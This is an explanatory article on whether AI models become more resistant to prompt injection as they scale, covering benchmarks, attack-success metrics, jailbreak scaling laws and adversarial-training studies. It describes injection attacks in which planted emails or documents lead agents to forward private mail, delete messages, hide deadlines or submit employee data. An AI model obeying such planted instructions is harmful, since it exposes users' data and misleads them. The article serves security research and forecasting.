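# Forecasting whether AI models will become more resistant to prompt injection as they scale

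## Prompt injection and the meanings of model scale

Prompt injection is an attack that makes an AI model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The targets are large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train first to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and then to carry out requests. The attacker can type the instructions into the conversation (direct injection) or hide them in content that the model reads while it works, such as a web page, document or email (indirect injection). Indirect attacks matter most for agents, which are models that use tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or browsing the web. Developers keep releasing larger and more capable models, and people who want to rely on agents would like to know whether each generation will be harder to hijack than the last. There are serious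 arguments on both sides.

### A message to an email assistant

Simon Willison's *Prompt injection* (2023) illustrates the attack with a prototype phone assistant built by the developer Justin Alvey. The assistant transcribed his spoken requests and passed them to ChatGPT, which could search his email and send replies. Suppose the owner of such an assistant asks whether any important mail has come in. The assistant's software fetches the unread messages and pastes their text into the model's input for summarising. One message, from a stranger without the owner's password or access to the phone, contains a line instructing the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to the stranger's address, then delete those emails and the stranger's message. If the model treats that line as a request, it forwards the emails and deletes all four messages, and the owner hears a summary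 of whatever is left.

By January 2026, an attack very close to the one Willison had described as possible had worked on a commercial product. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes how a single untrusted message made the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, send the contents of dozens of other emails to a form the attacker controlled. Some of those emails contained financial, legal or medical information. The user had asked only for a summary of recent mail. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

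Prompt injection can cause harm without theft. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in attacking agents. In one scenario, a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent uses only routine actions and sends nothing out of the mailbox, but the user relies on the summary and misses the deadline.

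The public learned of direct injection first. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would stop translating a text and print a taunt if the text contained an instruction to do so, even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection and showed that text on a web page, invisible to human visitors, could take control of the Bing chat assistant when it read the page.

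### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and produces its output one token at a time. An email assistant's software builds the input by joining the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the contents of the emails end to end. A stranger's line in an email therefore reaches the model in the same form as the owner's request, as tokens in that sequence.

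Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that it never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that this solution does not carry over, because a language model has no internal boundary between data and instructions. Willison had hoped in 2022 for a language-model version of the parameterised query, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build on current designs.

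Developers use special markers to show where their instructions, the user's request and a tool's output begin and end, and they train the model to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool, so a fetched email ranks lowest. But the markers are themselves only input, and the model has to learn to treat them as decisive. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal states of several models and found that the models identify a speaker mainly by how the text sounds. When the style and the marker conflict, the models tend to go by the style. Willison's hostile line fits this finding rather well, because it opened with the same word that introduced the assistant's own turns in Alvey's prompt.

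Ye and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which a model might resist. It might perceive that the stranger's line came from an email and decline to obey it, however the attacker phrases it. Or it might have seen many requests to forward private mail during training and learned to refuse similar ones. Perception should carry over to attacks nobody has tried yet, whereas memorised patterns fail as soon as the attacker finds a new wording. The distinction matters for forecasting because both kinds of model could earn the same score on a collection of familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on memorisation.

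### Whose instructions count, and what the model refuses

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) argued that they "are not the same thing". A jailbreak requests content that the developer has decided the model should refuse to give anyone, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. With prompt injection, the problem is whether the instruction comes from someone with the authority to give it. Forwarding three emails is fine when the owner of the mailbox asks for it, so the action alone doesn't reveal the attack.

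Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, says that Claude should take instructions from its "principals": Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should treat any instructions in "conversational inputs", such as emails, search results and tool outputs, as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but decide what to do based on what the user wants.

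Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore do little against injection. *Silent Egress*, a 2026 study of agents that leak data through web requests, notes that an indirect injection presents the malicious step as part of a legitimate task, so the model may treat compliance as helpful. Jailbreaking and injection overlap when a user disguises a message as the developer's instructions to get past a refusal, which is an attempted jailbreak by direct injection. Even so, a new model could become more resistant to one but not the other, so forecasters should specify which they mean.

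### Size, compute and capability

People use "scale" to mean at least three things. A model's parameter count is the number of values that training adjusts. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done in training, measured in floating-point operations. General capability is how well the trained model performs across a wide range of tasks.

These come apart easily. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

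training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²³ operations, as does training a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The two models are equally large by compute, but the first has ten times as many parameters. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which reports a contest to find tasks where larger models do worse, uses "larger" to mean more training compute, whether the increase comes from parameters or data. Capability is an even looser measure of scale, since better data or methods can raise it while the model stays the same size. Outsiders often cannot check these figures for commercial models. *Inverse Scaling* had no compute figure for GPT-4, and its charts show it off to one side.

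A new release usually changes all three quantities together, along with the safety training. If attacks succeed half as often after the release, any of these changes could be responsible. Safeguards, meaning defences outside the model's own behaviour, complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Safe Url can stop an attack even if the attacker has already hijacked the model completely.

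Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, is the part of safety training that bears most directly on injection. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes OpenAI's version, in which a language model is trained by trial and error to find injections that work. Whenever it finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against that class. A simpler method uses artificial conflicts between messages. In exercises OpenAI wrote, a trusted message gives a rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a less trusted message is designed to make the model break it. A short program checks the answer, and the model earns a reward for keeping the rule. After this training, GPT-5 Mini's score on TensorTrust, an academic test of such conflicts, rose from 0.76 to 0.91 where the user's message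 conflicted with the developer's, with no increase in the model's size. However, its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model slipped from 0.71 to 0.66.

Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model spends thinking before it answers or acts. Many current models first write out a chain of intermediate thoughts, and developers can often choose its length, so the same model may behave differently at different settings. Extra thinking lets a model check where an instruction came from, and *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which it reduced successful attacks. The survey also notes that written-out reasoning gives attackers more places to insert text. For instance, an attacker can forge a passage that sounds like the model's own thoughts. Any comparison of models should therefore report the reasoning setting. Dziemian and colleagues switched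 thinking off for ten of the 13 models in their competition, out of fairness to models that lack it, so their results for those ten apply only to the models with thinking off.

### Why resistance might rise or fall with capability

Models may become more resistant to prompt injection as they scale if they get better at understanding what their users want. A model with that understanding can spot an injection without relying on markers, because someone who asks for a summary of the morning's mail is very unlikely to want three messages forwarded to a stranger. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) gives a small example from procurement, in which a document carried a hidden instruction to record a quoted price as one cent. A Claude Sonnet model entered the true total of $11,040 and added a note that it had ignored a suspected injection. OpenAI says that models became less vulnerable to plain commands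 planted in web pages as they became smarter, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human would.

Greater intelligence helps a model notice that something is odd, but it cannot by itself supply a missing fact, and attackers have exploited this limit. OpenAI gives the example of a 2025 email that reads like an ordinary follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Partway through, it states that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing, with a user who had asked for research on the day's emails about hiring. Because the request fits the task, a model would have to know what the user had authorised in order to reject it. That information may not be in the model's input, whereas a human assistant could ask the user.

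One reason for pessimism is that developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that does this better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. *Silent Egress* adds that stronger models use tools more reliably, that their longer inputs leave more room for hostile text, and that better reasoning makes multi-step attacks easier to execute. It argues that a model that followed instructions perfectly would also carry out injected ones exactly as written.

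That last step does not follow, because the mailbox's owner or the developer can also instruct the model to ignore commands found in emails, and a perfect follower of instructions would have to follow that one too. The outcome depends on which instruction the model ranks higher when they conflict, and skill at following instructions does not determine that ranking. The worry still applies to a model that has learned to obey instructions but not how to rank them. *Inverse Scaling* suggests that this is why performance on its injection task first improved with training compute and then got worse: the smallest models could not do the assigned task, and the larger ones had become able to obey the planted command. The decline might not be permanent. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) proposes that mid-sized models perform a distracting task because they have just become able to, while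 still larger models can recognise it as a distraction and do the real task instead.

Competence creates a further complication, because a hijacked model still has to carry out the attacker's plan. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for agents, found more capable models easier to attack, and explains this partly by the clumsiness of weak models, which often bungle the malicious task even after the injection has taken hold. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) likewise warns against reading a low success rate as resistance when the model may simply have failed to produce anything usable. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is thus roughly a product:

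attack success rate = (chance that the model accepts the injected command) × (chance that it then completes the attacker's task)

In a hypothetical example, a weak model accepts 80% of injected commands and completes 20% of those it accepts, so 16% of attacks succeed. A better model accepts 60% and completes 80% of those, which raises the attack success rate to 48%. A still better model accepts 10% and completes 95% of those, which lowers the rate to 9.5%. The share of commands accepted falls at every step, but the attack success rate triples before it drops. Newer models can therefore look worse even while they steadily improve at distinguishing commands from data, and a forecaster who sees only the final rate cannot tell which factor changed. In actual comparisons, *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for agents, found no consistent advantage for newer or more capable models.

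Finally, people give more capable models more to do. Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, and he holds that the only sure remedy is to remove one of the three. An email assistant has all three by its nature. Broad instructions add to the risk. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that telling an agent to review one's emails and take whatever action is needed makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023 that autonomy would amplify the risk. All of this raises the number of injections a model meets and the damage each success can do, though it doesn't make the model more likely to accept a given injection. If a new model falls for attacks half as often, but its owner trusts it more and lets it read four times as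 much untrusted mail, the expected number of successful attacks doubles.

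## Turning the question into something that can be measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report of test results released with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, reports attack success rates from 0% to 63%. The rates differ because the tests covered several kinds of work, several attackers and several ways of running the model. The question "Will robustness improve?" can't be answered until at least six such details are specified.

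### Six choices behind one number

The task setting matters a good deal. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in coding and in computer use, where the model works a screen by clicking and typing. The attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. With thinking off and 200 attempts, Shade's success rate was 17.5% in coding and 28.6% in computer use. Much smaller changes of setting can matter too. Scale AI's *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* tests 728 combinations of task and attack twice, once with complete instructions and once with a detail missing, so that the agent has to ask for it. Most commercial models that were nearly immune with complete instructions became vulnerable when they had to ask, and only Claude Opus 4.7 stayed robust in both cases.

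The number of attempts matters at least as much. In coding with thinking on, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.3% of the time, but attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 10.0% of the time.

A question also has to specify whether the attacks come from a fixed attack set, written in advance, or from an adaptive attacker, who refines them after seeing how the target responds. An attacker described as adaptive may have adapted to models other than the one being tested. In the coding test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Shade used attacks it had optimised against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios. This is a weaker form of adaptation than refining the attacks against Opus 5 itself.

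Safeguards cut the computer-use figure from 28.6% to 14.3%. For browsing, Anthropic gives Opus 4.5 rates of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. "Safeguards on" is therefore still ambiguous, because a developer can replace the safeguards without changing the model.

Turning thinking on or off can also change the result. In the computer-use test, turning it on cut the attack success rate from 28.6% to zero. But with thinking on, Opus 4.8, a later model, resisted attacks better in coding and worse in browsing, so a forecaster cannot assume a standard correction for thinking.

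Finally, the question may be about the best model or the typical one. On a Gray Swan test of five leading models in late 2025, attackers with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against the most robust model and 51.1% of the time against the middle one. The middle model's rate is closer to what the owner of an ordinary email assistant faces, whereas a single company can lower the best model's rate by improving its training.

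### Success within k attempts

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and attempts are independent, then each fails with probability 1 − p and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

That Gray Swan test, called Agent Red Teaming (ART), shows how well the formula works. It grew out of a public competition in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 scenarios. The organisers kept 4,700 attacks as a reusable test. For the Opus 4.5 release, Gray Swan took attacks that had worked on several models and measured success after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Willison (2025) reproduces the chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5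 resists prompt injections better than rivals* identifies Gray Swan's benchmark as its source. The predicted columns below are illustrative and calculated from the single-attempt rates.

| Model (thinking on) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, reported | 10 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, reported | 100 attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
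| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | >99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | >99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | >99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | >99.9% |

The formula's estimate is too high for every model, by 36 percentage points for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts. The formula assumes a single p for all scenarios, but the 4.7% is an average, and some scenarios are much easier to break than others. The easy ones are broken within the first few attempts, and more attempts then help only against the hard ones. Ten failures in a scenario are evidence that it is hard, so the eleventh attempt is less likely to succeed than the first one seemed to be.

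An invented example closely matches the real curve. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. Attackers would then succeed in 4.7% of scenarios after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Two adjustable numbers can fit three data points fairly easily, and the real scenarios surely don't fall into two neat groups, but there is direct evidence that difficulty varies this much. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran a baseline attacker against the open model gpt-oss-20b 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where it never succeeded.

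Similar attacks may also flatten the curve, because a hundred near-copies of one email amount to little more than one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a figure for many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ from one another, and recommends counting the distinct responses they draw from the model.

The explanation matters for predictions beyond the last measured point. If 37% of scenarios are unbreakable, a thousand attempts against Opus 4.5 would still succeed in only 63% of scenarios. But the unbroken share fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at a hundred. If each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor, it would fall to about 21% at a thousand, and attackers would succeed in 79% of scenarios. Both calculations are illustrations, and the published numbers are not enough to show which is right.

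Even the ranking of models can depend on k. In the table, GPT-5.1 does slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro at one attempt but better at ten and at a hundred. The gap at one attempt is too small to rely on, but rankings of attack methods can also reverse, with larger gaps. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared methods of jailbreaking GPT-4.1-mini. Random alterations of the text did worse than a learned attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

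### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

Anthropic's more recent reports give two rates for each test. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. These can tell very different stories, as the results for Opus 5 with thinking on and safeguards off show:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempt-level rate | Scenarios broken |
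|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

The two settings are equally safe by the first measure, but the successes in coding are spread over a third of the scenarios, while all of those in computer use, roughly 15 out of 2,800 attempts, occurred in a single scenario. The independence formula would have predicted at least one success in about two thirds of the scenarios in each setting.

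Which rate is more useful depends on the attack. If a stranger sends the same hostile email to a million mailboxes, the attempt-level rate better estimates the share of owners who lose their mail. The scenario-level rate is the better guide when an attacker targets one mailbox and can keep sending emails until one works. But scenario-level rates are meaningful only alongside the number of attempts allowed. Anthropic's browsing test allows ten per scenario, so its scenario counts can't be compared with those in the table.

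### How success grows with more attempts

Researchers have looked for a law that predicts success at large k from tests at small k. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, where one person can sample a model's answers thousands of times. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that when an attacker keeps trying random variations of a forbidden request, the success rate across N attempts roughly follows a power law, −log(success rate) = aN^(−b), with a and b fitted to each model. When the success rate is already high, every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the share of requests that still fail by a constant factor.

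Feng and colleagues derived such a law by assuming that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are nearly impossible to break. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

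In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) asked when growth is polynomial, as in these power laws, and when it is exponential. They attacked models by adding strings of odd-looking text to harmful requests. In their example, Llama-3-8B refuses to explain identity theft until the string is added. They call this prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak because the user supplies both the request and the string.

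Their argument starts from the probability P that a single answer is safe, which varies from prompt to prompt. If samples are independent once the prompt is fixed, all k answers to it are safe with probability P^k, so the overall chance that the attacker fails is the average of P^k over prompts. For large k, only the safest prompts contribute to that average. The authors therefore make an assumption about the upper end of the distribution. P has a maximum, e^(−μ), and the share of prompts within a small relative distance ε of that maximum is about c × ε^ν. It follows that

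chance that all k samples are safe ≈ constant × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

If some prompts come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, the maximum is 1, μ is zero and only the polynomial factor remains. Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution is one such case. If even the safest prompt has some chance of an unsafe answer, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With ν = 0.5, for example, going from 100 samples to 1,000 reduces the chance of failure about threefold when μ = 0 and about 25,000-fold when μ = 0.01, which corresponds to a 1% chance of an unsafe answer from the safest prompt.

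In the experiments, growth was polynomial without an added string and could turn exponential with one. A stronger model, called GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed close to polynomial under attack, while Llama-3.2-3B did not. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly consistent behaviour in models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The paper also presents a theoretical model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the added string acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers towards unsafe regions, with longer strings acting like stronger fields. This theoretical model reproduces both polynomial and exponential growth, but it uses only two possible tokens and a simplified way of sampling them, so the distribution of P measured on real prompts is better evidence.

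*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both laws. Using open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 harmful prompts, Biroli found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, rather than staying fixed. Biroli argues that the exponential phase can result from the test's limited size. A model's chance of resisting a single attempt differs by prompt, and for each prompt its chance of resisting all N attempts falls exponentially with N. The overall curve averages 400 such declines. After enough attempts, the model has almost certainly complied with all but the hardest prompt, so the curve follows that prompt's decline. This could also explain why Halder and colleagues saw exponential growth under stronger attacks, since those need fewer attempts to get the model to comply with the hardest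 prompt. However, Biroli did not test the optimised strings they used, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

The size effect is if anything a larger worry for tests of agents, which often have only 14, 28 or 40 scenarios. All these laws also assume independent samples, and attackers who revise each attempt after seeing the last one violate that assumption. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead measures effort by the attacker's computing resources and fits a curve that levels off. A forecaster does better to choose a k that the test measures than to convert from one k to another.

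Biroli's data also show that measured attack success depends heavily on the judge. Given the same answers from a model, one automated judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. People who checked samples without knowing the verdicts agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Agent tests can often avoid this problem, since a program can check whether the agent sent an email, for example. Anthropic's browsing test used a Claude model as the grader in 2025 and had switched to a programmatic check by 2026. The change improved the test but makes the two years' figures harder to compare.

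### How a test wears out

In July 2025, ART looked very hard for models. A single attack query succeeded on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was dropping ART as its main test for comparing models because Claude models had been near the maximum score for several releases. The Opus 5 report a month later did not include it.

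Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It adds coding and computer use to ART's tool use, and it reports attack success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Opus 4.5's 33.6% within ten attempts on ART and Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 on IPI therefore shouldn't be plotted as one trend. Models that took both tests, such as Claude Sonnet 5, give only a weak basis for comparing the two, because ART scores near zero are poor predictors of IPI scores. Some models' IPI results aren't comparable even with each other, because the competitors who wrote the attacks had practised on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6, which puts those two at a disadvantage.

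Once a model resists every attack in a test, switching to stronger attacks can also make resistance seem to fall when it hasn't. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking on in the 2025 computer-use test, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger ones. In the 2026 reports, Shade broke Opus 4.8 in 7 of 14 computer-use scenarios with thinking on. A better attacker is a likelier reason for the difference than newer models having become far easier to hijack.

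Small differences between attack success rates mean little when the rates are near zero. Adding a safeguard appeared to raise Opus 5's attempt-level rate in computer use from 0.39% to 0.43% with thinking off, a difference of one successful attempt out of 2,800. Even a measured rate of zero doesn't show that a system is secure. Willison (2026) discusses an email agent built on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets, and still advises against relying on such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. If those attempts were independent and equally good, they would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but that bound would not apply to a better attacker.

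### A vague question and a precise one

One prediction-market question shows what goes wrong without these details. *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking and "prompt injection" attacks* asks whether a leading model that anyone can download will meet that standard by the start of each year from 2026 to 2030. Under its resolution criteria, "reliably withstand" means that no research papers show how to break the model, that people generally agree breaking it is hard, and that the model has been out for a while. The model doesn't have to be perfect, and the question lists Linux and Chrome as software that meets the standard today.

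This question is about something people care about, but two forecasters could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. It doesn't say how many people must agree or how long "a while" is, and it combines jailbreaks with prompt injection. The examples, Linux and Chrome, also fail the first criterion, because researchers regularly publish ways to break them.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, offers a better pattern. It asked for the highest score that any AI model would achieve by April 30, 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software. The forecasters' combined estimate was 84.7% and the answer was 83%, and nobody had to argue about what the question meant. A question about injection can take the same form, if someone publishes the number. That is a real constraint. When VentureBeat compared disclosures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, only Anthropic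 had published rates by setting, by number of attempts and with safeguards on and off. A question that covers several companies needs a test run by an outsider. Here is an example written for illustration:

> **Will the attack success rate against the typical leading model be below 5% on the IPI benchmark by June 30, 2027?**
>
> The question covers the generally available model with the highest price per output token from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on that date. Each model's score is the attack success rate within 15 attempts on the first-quarter 2026 version of Gray Swan's IPI benchmark (28 scenarios, 1,130 fixed attacks covering coding, computer use and tool use), with thinking on. Claude models are tested without added safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, as in Anthropic's July 2026 report. The question resolves Yes if the median of the three rates is below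 5%, and No if it is 5% or higher. Figures must come from Gray Swan or a developer's published report by July 31, 2027, and Gray Swan's take precedence. The same company's next most expensive model replaces any model used to collect the attacks. The question is void if fewer than three rates are available or if only a later version of the test has been run.

The question is about the middle model because the best one was already at 2.0% in July 2026, so the answer for that model would have been almost certain. The closing date is near because ART lasted only about a year, and each extra month makes the question more likely to be voided. The question covers only known attacks, so a forecaster who wants to know about determined attackers would need a second question with the same dates and models but an adaptive attacker instead of the fixed set of attacks.

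## Whether size or reasoning time alone makes a model harder to hijack

If newer models resist prompt injection better, predicting whether that trend will continue requires knowing its cause. Developers will probably keep adding parameters and training compute, so any resistance that comes with size will keep increasing even if no one works on it. Resistance from adversarial training will last only as long as developers continue that training and it covers the attacks people try. Researchers can't separate the two effects by comparing commercial releases, because a company usually changes both size and training at once. They can separate them better with families of open models, which come in several sizes built in much the same way.

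### Ten sizes trained on the same text

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mainly tested Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All ten were trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so parameters and training compute rise together while the data and method stay fixed. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more modern family that is closer to the models people use, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models are harder to compare by size because their developers have not released the training data, and Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on more text than the larger ones.

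The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which normally scores possible next tokens, with one that picks between two labels. They then trained it on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks. In two of the tasks, the model decided whether an email was spam or whether a film review was positive. In two others, it compared a pair of conversations with a chatbot and picked the one in which the chatbot was more helpful or more harmless. In the last two, it checked whether two passwords matched or decided which of two words was longer. For a further test, StrongREJECT, the researchers used unmodified Qwen2.5 chat models and measured how often they refused harmful requests.

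Every attack added a short string of tokens to the end of the input. The simplest tried random strings of ten tokens until one worked. The strongest, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), also used ten tokens. It used the model's gradients to find single-token swaps that should push the model towards the wrong label, kept the best swap and repeated the process. A third attack, BEAST, built a string of 25 tokens one at a time while keeping the seven most promising versions. The resulting strings are gibberish, such as one added to a notice about a failed schedule download that begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid".

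An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand, which keeps a weak model's ordinary mistakes out of the attack success rate. It also helps that the tasks were mostly easy. Even the smallest Pythia model got 98% of the spam examples right.

Size had no consistent effect. It seemed to help a great deal on film reviews, where GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On word lengths, size made no visible difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed, with some benefit on film reviews and harmlessness, none on spam and no obvious benefit on helpfulness.

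The models improved steadily with size only on StrongREJECT. Howe and colleagues think this is because the Qwen2.5 chat models, unlike the classifiers, had already received safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it. This is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it because every chat model compared had some form of safety training.

The attacker's effort had a much more regular effect. If p is the attack success rate and C is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

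log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(C) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the task. When p is small, it grows in proportion to C^a. With a = 0.5, for example, an attacker who spends four times as much succeeds twice as often. Howe and colleagues measured C as a fraction of the compute that went into training the target, because each step of an attack costs more to run on a larger model. On that scale, a was usually a little lower for larger models, so extra effort bought the attacker less. There were exceptions here too, including BEAST on spam, where larger models gave way faster.

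### What changes once training is added

Howe and colleagues then trained the same classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and clean data. They strengthened the attack over the rounds because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped producing examples the classifier could learn from.

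Adversarial training worked quickly at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. This took far less compute than making a model bigger. For Pythia on spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of the original training compute cut the success rate of a fixed-strength attack from 50% to under 10%. On the same task, a fiftyfold increase in parameters had made the model more vulnerable.

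Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of resistance. But each round took so much more compute on a larger model that the total was higher. Needing fewer examples is valuable when successful attacks are scarce because skilled people have to write them. If an automated attacker can produce as many as the developer wants, compute is the limit, and a smaller model needs less of it to reach the same resistance. Training didn't widen the gap between sizes, and where large models started with an advantage, they kept it.

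A developer can't train on every attack, so it matters how far the training carries over. Classifiers of every size that were trained against GCG also resisted BEAST. When the researchers moved the GCG string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string went at the start, no model reliably resisted it. But training on random strings helped small models much more than large ones, cutting GCG's success against the small models from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can still gain from simply learning that odd endings are suspicious, and that large models need harder examples.

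The study's most useful result for forecasting concerns what happens when both sides spend more. For each size of Pythia, the researchers worked out how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount of adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

attack compute needed ∝ (adversarial training compute)^s

and s was below 1 for every size. Suppose, as an illustration, that s is 0.5. A developer who spends four times as much on training then forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both spend four times as much, the attacker comes out ahead and the success rate rises above 2%. The developer's position was worse still against attacks that the training had not covered.

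However, the balance shifted towards the defender as models grew. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and Howe and colleagues present it as a possibility. They also note that GCG uses a lot of compute to generate training examples, so a more efficient method might change the balance. The developer's figure covers training, which happens once, while the attacker's covers an attack on a single input. An attacker who had to optimise a new string for every mailbox would need a great deal of compute, but one who found a string that worked everywhere would not.

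### How far a classifier resembles an agent

The classifiers in this study never had to determine whose instructions to follow. The attack adds a nonsense string, which contains no command, to the end of an email, and the model fails by choosing the wrong label. An email assistant that forwards private messages to a stranger makes a different mistake. It treats a readable sentence as a request from someone entitled to make it, then carries out that request, often over several steps. Size could easily affect these failures in different ways. GCG also needs access to the model's internals, which someone attacking a commercial assistant normally lacks.

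The password and word-length tasks most resemble prompt injection, because their prompts tell the model to ignore anything after the last password or word, which is where the attack string appears. On these two tasks, model size made almost no difference to how quickly GCG's success grew with attacker effort. This is weak evidence that size alone does not make models better at ignoring untrusted text.

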